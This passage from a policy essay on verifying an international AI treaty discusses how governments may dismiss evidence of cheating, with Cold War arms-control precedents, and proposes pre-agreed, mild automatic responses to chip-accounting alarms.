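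In all these responses, someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough. One critic argues that Plan A includes strong instruments but sets no standard of conduct for the people who interpret the results. In the failures the AI Futures Project itself imagines, the monitoring often works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or officials approve risky projects because they are biased toward their own success.

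Governments have political reasons to explain evidence away. Iklé expected that an injured state might decline to punish a violation in order to protect other policies that seemed more promising. A newspaper article in the same CIA file as Nitze's speech cites unnamed sources who said that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower an estimate of the Soviet missile force. The Senate was then considering the INF Treaty, and a high estimate suggested that the Soviet Union had not declared all its missiles.

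The temptation to dismiss a finding would be stronger with AI. A president who accepts that the rival is cheating may have to choose between a race that could kill everyone and an attack on a nuclear power. It would be much more welcome to conclude that the chip records are wrong, and if two in three alarms are false, that conclusion would usually be correct.

States could reduce this temptation by deciding in advance what follows each kind of finding. For example, an unexplained shortage of 10,000 chips might automatically lead to inspections within five days, and a refusal might let the other side resume limited training. Automatic steps also make it harder for a cheater to avoid the consequences by making excuses. But they are safe only if they are mild. If every alarm ended the agreement, and each side wrongly flagged the other in 5 percent of years, two honest states would have only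 a 36 percent chance of keeping it for ten years.
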